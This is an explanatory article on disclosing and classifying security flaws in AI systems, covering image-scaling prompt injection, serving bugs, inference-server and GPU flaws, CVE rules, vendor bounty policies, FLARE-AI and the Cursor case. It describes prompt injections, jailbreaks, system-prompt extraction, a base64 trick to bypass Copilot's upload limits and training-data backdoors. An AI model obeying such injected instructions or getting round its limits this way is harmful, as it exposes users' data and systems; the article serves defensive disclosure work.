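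Google could train the model to ignore instructions in images, but that would only make the attack less likely to succeed. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product must shrink images, it should show the user the version that the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture instead. Trail of Bits also advises developers to require confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action, which would help against other prompt injections too. Switching to a less vulnerable scaling algorithm is not a reliable fix, because attackers can adapt.

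### When the servers make a model look worse

The serving layer can also cause trouble without an attacker, as in the three bugs that Anthropic found after users complained about Claude in August 2025:

| Bug | When it began | What it could do | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for longer inputs | August 5 | Lower the quality of answers | Mostly Anthropic's own platforms, with a small share on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI |
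| A wrong setting on some servers | August 25 | Put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Anthropic's API only |
| A compiler bug in the selection of tokens | Late August | Remove the most likely next token from consideration | Anthropic's API only |

The routing bug first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, but a bug that affects few requests can still affect many users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 55% chance of at least one misrouted request. In practice, the errors clustered because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same server. Some people therefore had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

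The compiler bug was even harder to reproduce. Claude chooses each token from a list of likely candidates, and the software used a fast, approximate method to find them. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). A workaround for an earlier rounding problem had hidden the bug from December 2024 until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug could appear or disappear depending on what ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

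Anthropic's usual tests did not catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most conversations that had gone wrong, unless users submitted them as feedback. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the routing bug began.

An outsider could have found part of the answer by sending the same prompts to different hosts. If stray Thai characters appeared through Anthropic's API but never through Bedrock, that would have suggested the fault was in the servers rather than the weights. The routing bug would have been harder to find this way. At its initial rate, a tester would have needed 373 independent requests for a 95% chance that at least one went to the wrong server, and the answer from that server might still have looked normal.

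Users cannot easily tell a serving problem from an application problem. During an application problem in the spring of 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning also kept prompts from matching the cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too quickly, which had looked like a billing problem.

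### One unsafe function in many inference servers

Providers and companies that host open models often run them on shared open-source software called inference servers. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how one dangerous piece of code spread to several of these servers. The Hacker News reported the findings in November 2025 in *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs*.

The parts of an inference server exchange messages, often through a library called ZeroMQ. The library has a convenient function that receives a message and unpacks it with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Unpacking a pickle can run any code the sender put in it. This is acceptable between trusted programs, but several servers accepted such messages without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could connect might therefore take control of the machine and steal prompts, customer data or the model without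 having to fool the model.

Oligo found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Developers had copied code between projects, sometimes line by line. The vulnerable file in SGLang even began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, another inference server. The projects responded in different ways:

| Project | CVE | Response by the time of Oligo's report |
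|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with a safe format in October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default in May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from a trusted sender in May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with a safe format in June 2025 |
| SGLang | None | Made incomplete fixes |
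| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | Left the flaw in this research project |

Each project had its own copy, so patching one did not fix the others. The two projects without a complete fix also had no CVE to warn their users.

The number of companies at risk is unclear. SGLang lists xAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and many others as adopters, but an attacker would have to reach the vulnerable connection, which a company can keep inside a private network. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working inference servers, but an open connection alone does not prove that the software behind it has this flaw.

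Researchers found ShadowMQ by reading public source code, and black-box testing of a chatbot would almost certainly have missed it. Such testing would almost certainly miss hardware flaws too. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes graphics chips that did not clear part of their memory between programs. On one AMD chip running a small language model, another program could collect about 181 MB of leftover data per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer very accurately. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running side by side and clears data between them. Whoever runs the chip has to use that mode, and a shop that rents its model through an API cannot check whether the host uses it.

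## Does unwanted model behaviour count as a vulnerability?

The unsafe pickle function in inference servers is an ordinary software bug, and four of the six affected projects have a CVE for it. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because it can produce text the provider forbids without giving the attacker anyone's data or control of any machine. The classification affects whether the vendor investigates, the finder gets paid and other users hear of the problem.

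### What a CVE requires

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue CVEs, and many are software companies that do so for their own products. The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on August 25, 2026. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes "conditions or behaviors" that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy".

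Every CVE record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and the flaw must have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access. If a shop's assistant writes a rude poem at a visitor's request, nobody gains any access, but if it gives the visitor another customer's address, it breaks confidentiality.

A flaw can get a CVE even if users can't do anything about it, such as install an update, though people often add that condition. Under the rules, users' ability to act is a reason to publish a CVE, but the potential for significant harm is enough. There is a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Microsoft published a CVE for EchoLeak even though it had already fixed the flaw on its own servers.

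One rule especially relevant to AI is that getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific implementation flaw. EchoLeak earned a CVE because it allowed data theft. Under this rule, getting past Copilot's injection filter would probably not have earned one on its own. The rule might also exclude many jailbreaks, since providers' safety filters are imperfect detectors too.

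If a flaw is already public and the vendor's CNA declines to issue a CVE or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher authority in the CVE programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists.

### The CVE Program's guidance on AI

The 2026 rules mention AI only to forbid CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology. They contain no separate criteria for models. A CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should issue the CVE, so that people at least have a name for the problem.

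More detailed guidance has been slow to arrive. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group was drafting a document on AI in January 2025. By October, the group had a draft playbook on when to issue CVEs for problems such as prompt injection and unsafe model files. It told the Board that most issues arise in applications rather than in models, and members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, Palo Alto Networks calls for the CVE Program to adopt new standards for AI vulnerabilities. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* concerns vulnerabilities that AI companies discover with their models, not flaws in the models.

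CNAs already issue CVEs for prompt injection in applications. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task list). GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a case from August 2026 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of code and run Python on the agent's host. Both records name the product and the versions that fix the flaw.

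### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVEs should be issued for frameworks and applications, but rarely for models. It compares an attack on a model to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker write queries. NVIDIA argues that a model that responds badly to a hostile input is likewise doing normal inference, and that the application should have restricted access or detected the input.

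NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model deserves a CVE:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions for nearly all attacks. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or fool it, so a CVE would only record weaknesses that models are already known to have. If malicious code runs when a program loads a model file, NVIDIA blames the file format or the loading software.

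NVIDIA makes one exception, for backdoors that an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. NVIDIA accepts that a CVE may be useful here because the backdoor is in a specific set of weights that users can identify and replace. The CVE rules also let CNAs treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to make it malicious, but do not require this.

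Some evidence supports NVIDIA's argument. OpenAI and Google responded to the extraction of a model's final layer by changing their APIs, and neither had to retrain a model. But the argument has three weak points.

First, NVIDIA describes a CVE as requiring a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and omits the part of the current definition about security policies. A provider's ban on giving weapon instructions is a policy, but the rules do not settle whether it is a *security* policy, which is the main point in dispute.

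Second, a flaw does not have to be specific to one product. Products that share vulnerable code share a CVE. If many products depend on another product's function and that function cannot be used securely, the rules require a single CVE for all of them. NVIDIA therefore has to show more than that a weakness affects every model. Its practical objection is stronger, because users who receive a notice that every language model is open to jailbreaks still don't know which one to replace or what to install instead.

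Third, the comparison with SQL injection is imperfect, because prompts have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The application is still a good place for controls, but the model may have a weakness of its own.

### Four early entries

CVE-2019-20634 fits NVIDIA's view that any CVE should go to the application, even though the attack involves copying and fooling a model, both of which NVIDIA treats as normal inference. Proofpoint's Email Protection put its spam classifier's scores in the headers of emails. An attacker could collect the scores, train a copy of the classifier and use the copy to write malicious emails that the real one would rate favourably. But the CVE names a product, and Proofpoint could remove the scores from the headers without changing the model.

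The Cylance antivirus bypass, also from 2019, is harder to reconcile with that view. The weakness was in one company's model and the patch changed that model, so a flaw can be specific to one model and at least partly fixable. But the CERT Coordination Center expected similar attacks to remain possible, which is consistent with NVIDIA's point about weaknesses that all models share.

The centre also publishes its own numbered notes, which do not have to meet the CVE criteria. VU#425163, from 2020, covers a whole class of technology. It warns that attackers can get wrong answers from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors. VU#667211, from 2025, describes two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies.

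The first note gives users nothing to update, so a CVE for it would have been of little use. The second is closer to an ordinary vulnerability report, because each company could test the two techniques and try to block them. The notes show that an established security organisation considered model behaviour worth a public warning, but not that the behaviour deserved a CVE.

### The dispute over Copilot in January 2026

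In January 2026, the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. A blog post about the dispute by the security company TecnetOne lists direct and indirect prompt injections that revealed the system prompt, a way around the limits on file uploads, and the ability to run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. To get around the upload limits, Russell encoded a forbidden file as plain text with base64 and rebuilt it inside the session.

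Microsoft judged the reports by its published criteria. According to TecnetOne, Microsoft found that the behaviour crossed no security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reports that Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

Some experts defended Microsoft by calling prompt injection a known limitation of language models. Russell replied that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same inputs, so Copilot's problem must be poor validation rather than a limit that all models share.

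That comparison does not identify the layer at fault, because Copilot and Claude differ in both the model and the software around it. Microsoft turned on Claude models by default for most of Copilot's business customers on January 7, according to HackingPassion. Repeating the inputs in Copilot with a Claude model might have come closer to isolating the model's effect.

Even if Russell were right about the cause, the comparison would not settle the dispute. A flaw can be easy to avoid but harm only the person who triggers it, and stealing someone else's data is a security problem even if every model allows it. Microsoft had already made a similar distinction in 2025, when it described indirect prompt injection as a risk whenever an attacker controls part of a model's input, but counted only some of the results as security impacts.

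Microsoft's criteria predate this case. Its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for reports, excludes attempts to extract the system prompt and prompt injections that affect only the attacker. The program's revision history shows no substantive change to these exclusions after September 2025. Under OWASP's similar guidance, as TecnetOne summarises it, revealing a system prompt is not a vulnerability in itself but becomes a risk if the prompt contains secrets or the application relies on it to enforce security.

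Another Copilot attack from the same month, "Reprompt", shows what Microsoft does treat as a vulnerability. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes how a single link let an attacker hijack someone else's Copilot session and steal data from it. Microsoft patched the flaw in January. Reprompt was a prompt injection, like some of Russell's findings, but it harmed someone other than the attacker.

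Judging by the published accounts, Microsoft's decision fits the CVE rule that a vulnerability must have a security impact. The drawback is that attackers combine weaknesses. EchoLeak and SearchLeak each joined several steps, some of which would have looked harmless if reported separately. A researcher who finds only the first step may get no response until someone else finds the rest.

### What 264 vendors accept

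*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. The researchers looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found policies for 168 companies. For the other 96 (36%), they found no reporting channel, not even a security email address. About 40% of the companies paid for reports.

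Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 into three groups:

| Posture | Companies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Nine encourage AI reports and explain what they want, 29 add AI to their ordinary lists, and eight send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 | 66 run their own policies without mentioning AI, and 49 use a platform whose reporting form has AI categories |
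| Restrictive | 103 | 96 have no channel, and seven explicitly reject AI reports |

These figures do not quite match the 18%, since the 46 proactive companies and the seven that reject AI reports add up to 53. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may also still fix AI flaws. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had no AI-specific policy but patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection.

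The researchers then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of problem:

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without permission | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

Prompt injection appears only 14 times across 264 companies, so a researcher will usually find no answer in a vendor's policy. Although the counts are small, the pattern is clear. Vendors nearly always accept problems defined by the security guarantee they break, and are more likely to reject those defined by the technique or by what the model wrote. A researcher who uses prompt injection to read another customer's order is therefore better off reporting it as unauthorised access to data.

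The most common reason vendors gave for exclusions was a lack of demonstrable impact (eight cases), followed by expected model behaviour (seven). The travel company Skyscanner, for example, called some issues "an acceptable behavior from LLM models". Vendors made five exclusions because nobody could reproduce the results reliably, four because the risk was low, and two because the vendor could not patch the problem. OpenAI wrote that model security issues are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible.

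The vendor may have nothing to fix if a jailbreak affects only the person who wrote it. But if the vendor can't fix a problem, users may need a warning even more than if it could. Piao and colleagues call it worrying that companies release products they acknowledge they can never directly fix.

Companies that accept reports of AI flaws generally pay at least as much for them as for reports of other flaws. Of 33 programmes with public prices, 20 paid the same for both, nine usually paid more for AI flaws and four paid less.

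The problems that vendors exclude are among those the public hears about most. Of about 320 recorded incidents involving these companies, 26% concerned discrimination and toxic content and 15% concerned misinformation. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, so it probably misses security flaws that companies fixed quietly. The sample also leaves out most small businesses that only add a chatbot to their website, and the researchers' preliminary analysis suggests that such firms rarely mention AI in their policies.

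The study covers policies up to August 2025. Microsoft has since slightly narrowed its Copilot programme. On September 16, 2025, it removed "model manipulation" from its list of awards and revised its exclusions. Later changes, up to April 2026, mostly concerned eligible products, links and test accounts. Microsoft still gives no awards for harmful content, although it accepts reports of it under the heading "AI derived harm".

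### Scoring flaws that appear only sometimes

Once a vendor accepts a flaw, it has to decide how serious the flaw is. Microsoft has a separate severity table for AI, which is based mainly on what an attacker can achieve:

| What the attacker can do | Rating |
|---|---|
| Use prompt injection to steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges, without a click | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user clicks | Important |
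| Copy a model whose design or weights are confidential | Critical |
| Recover another user's confidential input | Important |
| Find out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extract the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |
| Make the model produce harmful content | No severity rating |

By these criteria, EchoLeak would be critical and SearchLeak, which needed a click, would be important. The category also affects the payment. Microsoft normally pays up to $8,000 for reports of manipulating a model's answers and up to $30,000 for reports of code injection. If a report fits several categories, the researcher gets the highest award that applies.

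The table has no column for how often an attack works. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, but gives no formula. It requires a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy" for attacks that infer training data or other hidden information, without specifying a number. Its bounty programme requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version, but sets no minimum success rate. A researcher whose attack works 2% of the time cannot tell from these documents whether it qualifies.

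A low success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can try many times. If a malicious email has an independent 2% chance of making each recipient's assistant leak data, sending it to 100 employees gives an 87% chance of at least one leak. The 2% chance matters much less if the attacker gets only one try, or if every failure alerts the victim.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale from 0 to 10, does not capture this difference well. Its rating for attack complexity is either low or high. Changing EchoLeak's complexity to high, with its other ratings the same, would lower its score from 9.3 to 7.5. The score would fall by the same amount whether the attack worked half the time or once in a hundred tries.

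OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, and announced the current draft in March (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a flaw's CVSS score with a score for the agent's risks, a multiplier for the threat and a factor for existing defences. The same flaw can therefore get different scores in two products if one agent has more access than the other.

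AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* describes non-determinism, one of the agent risks, as whether a flaw appears inconsistently, which makes it harder to detect. OWASP lists such factors as amplifying risk, so an intermittent flaw would apparently score higher under AIVSS, whereas a high complexity rating lowers its score under CVSS. Both approaches make some sense, because an unreliable attack is less useful to an attacker but also harder for a defender to find and confirm as fixed. A report that gives the number of successes and attempts, and the cost of each attempt, lets the vendor weigh these two effects, which a single score would hide.

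## Where should a flaw shared by several companies be reported?

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately before they publish it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. It has five steps:

1. Report: the researcher privately sends the company enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. Acknowledgement: the company confirms that the report has arrived.
3. Triage: the company reproduces the flaw and decides how serious it is and who should repair it.
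4. Fix: the company repairs the flaw and gives users the new version.
5. Publication: the researcher, the company or both describe the flaw in public, often with a CVE.

The alternative is full disclosure, publishing everything at once. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) explains that many people object to this because attackers may use the flaw before anyone has a defence. Coordinated disclosure still ends in publication because the flaw affects people outside the company. Many researchers set a deadline so that a company can't postpone publication forever. Under Trail of Bits' *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, or up to 104 if one is nearly ready. If the patch arrives within the 90 days, Trail of Bits publishes the details 30 days later.

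All five steps assume that someone knows which company should make the repair.

### When each company can point to another

In the hypothetical case of the shop assistant that leaked an order number after reading a malicious review, each company can blame another. The shop can say that its plugin vendor wrote the code. The vendor can say that the model obeyed a stranger's instructions, and the model's provider can say that the chat window should never have loaded an image from an unknown server. Each is partly right, so the report can stall at triage with all three.

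A researcher who finds a flaw often can't tell which company is responsible. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted about FLARE-AI, their shared reporting system, doubted that outsiders could tell whether training data or a system prompt had caused a problem in a closed product. Even when the cause is known, two companies may have to act to fix the flaw. Fahey reported a cache leak to OpenRouter, for example, but a large gateway needs the providers' help to keep its customers' caches separate.

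It is probably best to report the flaw first to the company that can stop the harm soonest, which is often the deployer or the plugin's vendor. If the behaviour also appears through the provider's API, the provider needs a report too. Of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues examined, 96 had no reporting channel. When a company has none, or when many companies are involved, the researcher can ask a coordinator to contact them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has done this work since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*.

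The same flaw can also appear separately in many products. In September 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven AI coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, keeps its settings in a file inside each project. An attacker could put commands in that file, and the agents would run them. Four of the eight had no patch at disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026).

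*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) notes that Microsoft had already fixed the same flaw in its code editor, VS Code, in 2021. Five of Manifold's eight reports came back as duplicates, meaning that someone else had already reported the problem. If each report covered one flaw, then at least one of the four unpatched flaws had been reported before, so a lack of reports cannot fully explain the missing patches.

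### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that researchers would not have to fill in a different form for every company. They surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC.

The 12 systems differ widely. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Only three of the 12 allow anonymous reports. Most lack separate fields for the model's version and the other details developers need for triage. Only two include a question about whether the researcher has published the flaw or plans to, although recipients said this affects how urgently they must act.

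Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might share a flaw. A researcher who tells only one company may therefore leave the others exposed.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which later questions appear. Answering yes to the third question stops the normal process and shows guidance on contacting specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The full form has 17 to 30 fields, six of which are compulsory.

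The software then suggests recipients. It lists the developer if the researcher has named a model, coordinators such as CERT/CC for security flaws, and incident databases for cases of actual harm. The researcher chooses from the list, and FLARE-AI sends each chosen recipient a machine-readable report. Researchers can also download the report and send it themselves, in which case FLARE-AI stores nothing.

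CERT/CC has connected the system to VINCE, its platform for coordinating disclosure. CERT/CC staff will review incoming reports and, where necessary, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue CVEs and public notes, such as the 2025 note on two jailbreaks.

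This human review matters because automatic routing depends on what the researcher already knows. If the researcher selects "unknown" as the model, the software has no developer to contact. Longpre and colleagues' sample report has a similar gap. It describes extracting a model's final layer through OpenAI's API and lists OpenAI and a general flaw database as the places to disclose it, but not Google, which also had to change its API because of the attack. A coordinator who understood the method could have added Google.

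Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination. They also leave for later work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or dependence on another company's API. These flaws are among the hardest to route, because they may not have begun at the company whose product fails.

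### Rules for researchers and a panel for disputes

FLARE-AI implements part of an earlier proposal. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) called for standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and offer safe harbour, and a shared system for distributing reports. FLARE-AI supplies a standard report and a way to distribute it, but it can't make a company accept a jailbreak report or promise not to sue.

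Neither design settles what happens when a company rejects a report. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues had proposed that an independent panel decide when researchers and a vendor disagree. The panel was part of Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, their version of coordinated disclosure for machine learning. Under their scheme, researchers test a model against the vendor's account of its purpose and scope, which can later expand to cover common uses the vendor did not foresee. Software helps reproduce the problem.

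The panel would be most useful when a vendor dismisses a report as part of the model's normal error rate. A 2024 event at the hacker conference DEF CON tested the idea. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed documentation of the models and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel handled the disputes. The event shows that the procedure can work in an organised setting, but a panel would have a harder job with three companies that blame one another, especially if none had agreed to accept its decision.

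### Telling 23 suppliers at once

The best-documented disclosure to many companies took place in 2021. Boucher and Anderson had found that unusual text characters could mislead language-processing systems, and that similar tricks could make a human reviewer see different program code from what the computer processes. They told four suppliers of language systems and 19 suppliers of software tools before publishing, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*.

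In *Talking Trojan* (2022), Boucher and Anderson examined how the companies responded. Some wanted reports through their own web form, and others through a bounty platform or by email. One group of operating-system maintainers used an encrypted mailing list, and governments preferred another platform. Many open-source projects had no way to receive reports confidentially. Light Blue Touchpaper's summary of the paper, also titled *Talking Trojan* (2022), warns that commercial bounty programmes and multi-vendor coordination have conflicting incentives, which could be dangerous. A bounty rewards a researcher for telling one company about a flaw, but if the flaw is shared, the researcher needs to tell that company's competitors too.

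Adding companies also makes it harder to choose a publication date, because waiting for the slowest one to release a patch gives details of the flaw more time to leak. Suppose each of 23 suppliers independently has a 90% chance of releasing a patch within 90 days and a 2% chance of leaking the details in that time. The chance that all 23 release a patch in time is 0.9^23, or about 9%, while the chance of at least one leak is about 37%.

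OpenAI proposed a way to manage this in October 2026, after a two-month effort to fix serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan. The software's maintainers first confirm the flaw and test a fix. They then tell organisations that need time to prepare, and after them governments and a wider group of distributors and operators. They publish guidance once the patch is out. An organisation hears early if it can protect many others, needs a long time to act and can keep a secret. A leak, an attack or a public patch that reveals the flaw would be a reason to change the timetable.

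The plan gives the final decision to the maintainers, which suits a flaw in one widely used program. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models has no such maintainers, so the companies would have to use a coordinator or agree on a date among themselves.

Researchers who find flaws in payment systems sometimes report them to regulators instead of companies. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) explains that its authors stopped reporting such flaws to banks because some companies outside the technology industry had responded with legal threats. They now report to banking regulators, who can push the whole industry to make repairs. The paper suggests that, with luck, regulators will also add a test to check that the flaw stays fixed. CERT/CC can contact every vendor and warn the public, but as a coordinator it has no comparable power over a vendor that does nothing.

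### Mindgard and Cursor

Coordinated disclosure can also fail when only one company is involved and the faulty layer is obvious. The AI code editor Cursor had a flaw in the application itself, unrelated to any model. On Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the project folder the user had just opened. If an attacker had put a program named git.exe there, Cursor ran it without asking, and kept running it while the project stayed open. Researchers at the security company Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of the Windows calculator.

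| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 15, 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's published security address |
| The following months | Cursor's head of security says that an automation failure blocked the usual process. Mindgard resubmits the report through the bounty platform HackerOne, where it is closed as "informative" and out of scope. After Mindgard objects, HackerOne reopens the report and reproduces the flaw |
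| February to April 2026 | Mindgard's requests for updates get no answer |
| July 14 | Mindgard publishes the details |
| July 17 | The flaw receives a CVE |
| August | Cursor says that it has fixed the flaw and tells users to install version 3.13.25 or later |

Most of the early history comes from Mindgard's own account, *Cursor 0day*. *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users*, published by It's FOSS, lists the unanswered requests. Mindgard waited 211 days, more than twice the usual 90, before publishing the flaw along with temporary protections, such as opening unfamiliar projects only on an isolated virtual machine.

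Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) says the company considered the report outside its bounty programme because customers share responsibility for security and decide which projects to open. Cursor also said the risk was limited because an attack needed a Windows user to open a folder that already contained the malicious file. Customers who handle untrusted projects could turn on a restricted mode called Workspace Trust. Cursor admitted it should have answered Mindgard sooner.

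In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard replied that a bounty programme's scope decides who gets paid, not whether customers need a fix. Workspace Trust was off by default, and its restricted mode disabled the AI features that people buy Cursor for. Developers open strangers' projects every day to inspect them.

Mindgard has the better argument on the main point. Other makers of developer tools had already fixed the same kind of flaw, and Cursor's eventual fix was simple. The editor now finds Git at a checked location instead of looking in the project folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.7 out of 10. Cursor was right that the attack had preconditions, but opening a project is a basic use of a code editor.

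Childs (2023) argues in *Adventures in Disclosure* that "disclosure drives action". The sequence of events here fits that view but doesn't prove it, because press reports quoted Cursor as saying it had addressed the flaw on July 13, the day before Mindgard published.

The lack of a clear notice also caused problems for Cursor's customers. One wrote on the company's forum, in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, that their security team had suspended its use. The customer could find only news articles about a fix, which most security reviews wouldn't accept as evidence. Cursor then confirmed in the same thread that it had changed the code itself. MITRE's CVE record, *CVE-2026-63093*, cites Mindgard's post and another outside advisory, but no advisory from Cursor.

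A label such as "informative" may be a weak indicator of whether a company will act. Within three days, Cursor fixed a flaw that let projects run commands, and it then closed the report as informative (Mascellino, 2026, *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*).

### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fully fix

Cursor could remove its flaw completely, but a provider may only be able to make prompt injections less likely to work. If researchers had to wait for a complete fix, they might never publish.

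Publication clearly helps in such cases, because deployers who learn of the attack can often protect themselves without the provider, but attackers learn about it too.

Researchers can reduce that harm by publishing in stages. They can describe the type of attack, the affected products, the success rate and the available protections, and give the exact working text only to companies that need it for testing. Under OpenAI's plan, each organisation similarly gets only the details it needs for its work. This offers limited protection because, as OpenAI warns, "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". For a flaw without a complete fix, the deadline should therefore depend on when deployers can have a useful defence in place, not on when the provider finishes its repair.

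Keeping a flaw secret may also give companies less time to fix it than it used to. Two groups independently found the PHP flaws, one of them with an OpenAI model. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Jacob, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source software, as being "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw that a researcher had found with a language model. If he is right, a long period of secrecy mainly keeps the information from defenders. He is more likely to be right about a simple coding error than about an attack that took an expert weeks to develop.

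### Reports of flaws that do not exist

Language models also make it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single repository on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 54 were AI-generated fakes. They included supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. All had still reached the US government's vulnerability database.

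If checking each report took two hours, a maintainer would spend 110 hours on that batch to find one real flaw. Genuine reports also add to the load. Greg (2026) quotes a message in which Stanley described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that the principles of coordinated disclosure still hold and that AI mainly changes the speed of reports and fixes. But the process depends on people having time for triage, so faster reporting alone can make it fail. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) report that participants in a July 2026 forum on AI-discovered flaws supported further work on data standards but reached no clear consensus on broader reforms.

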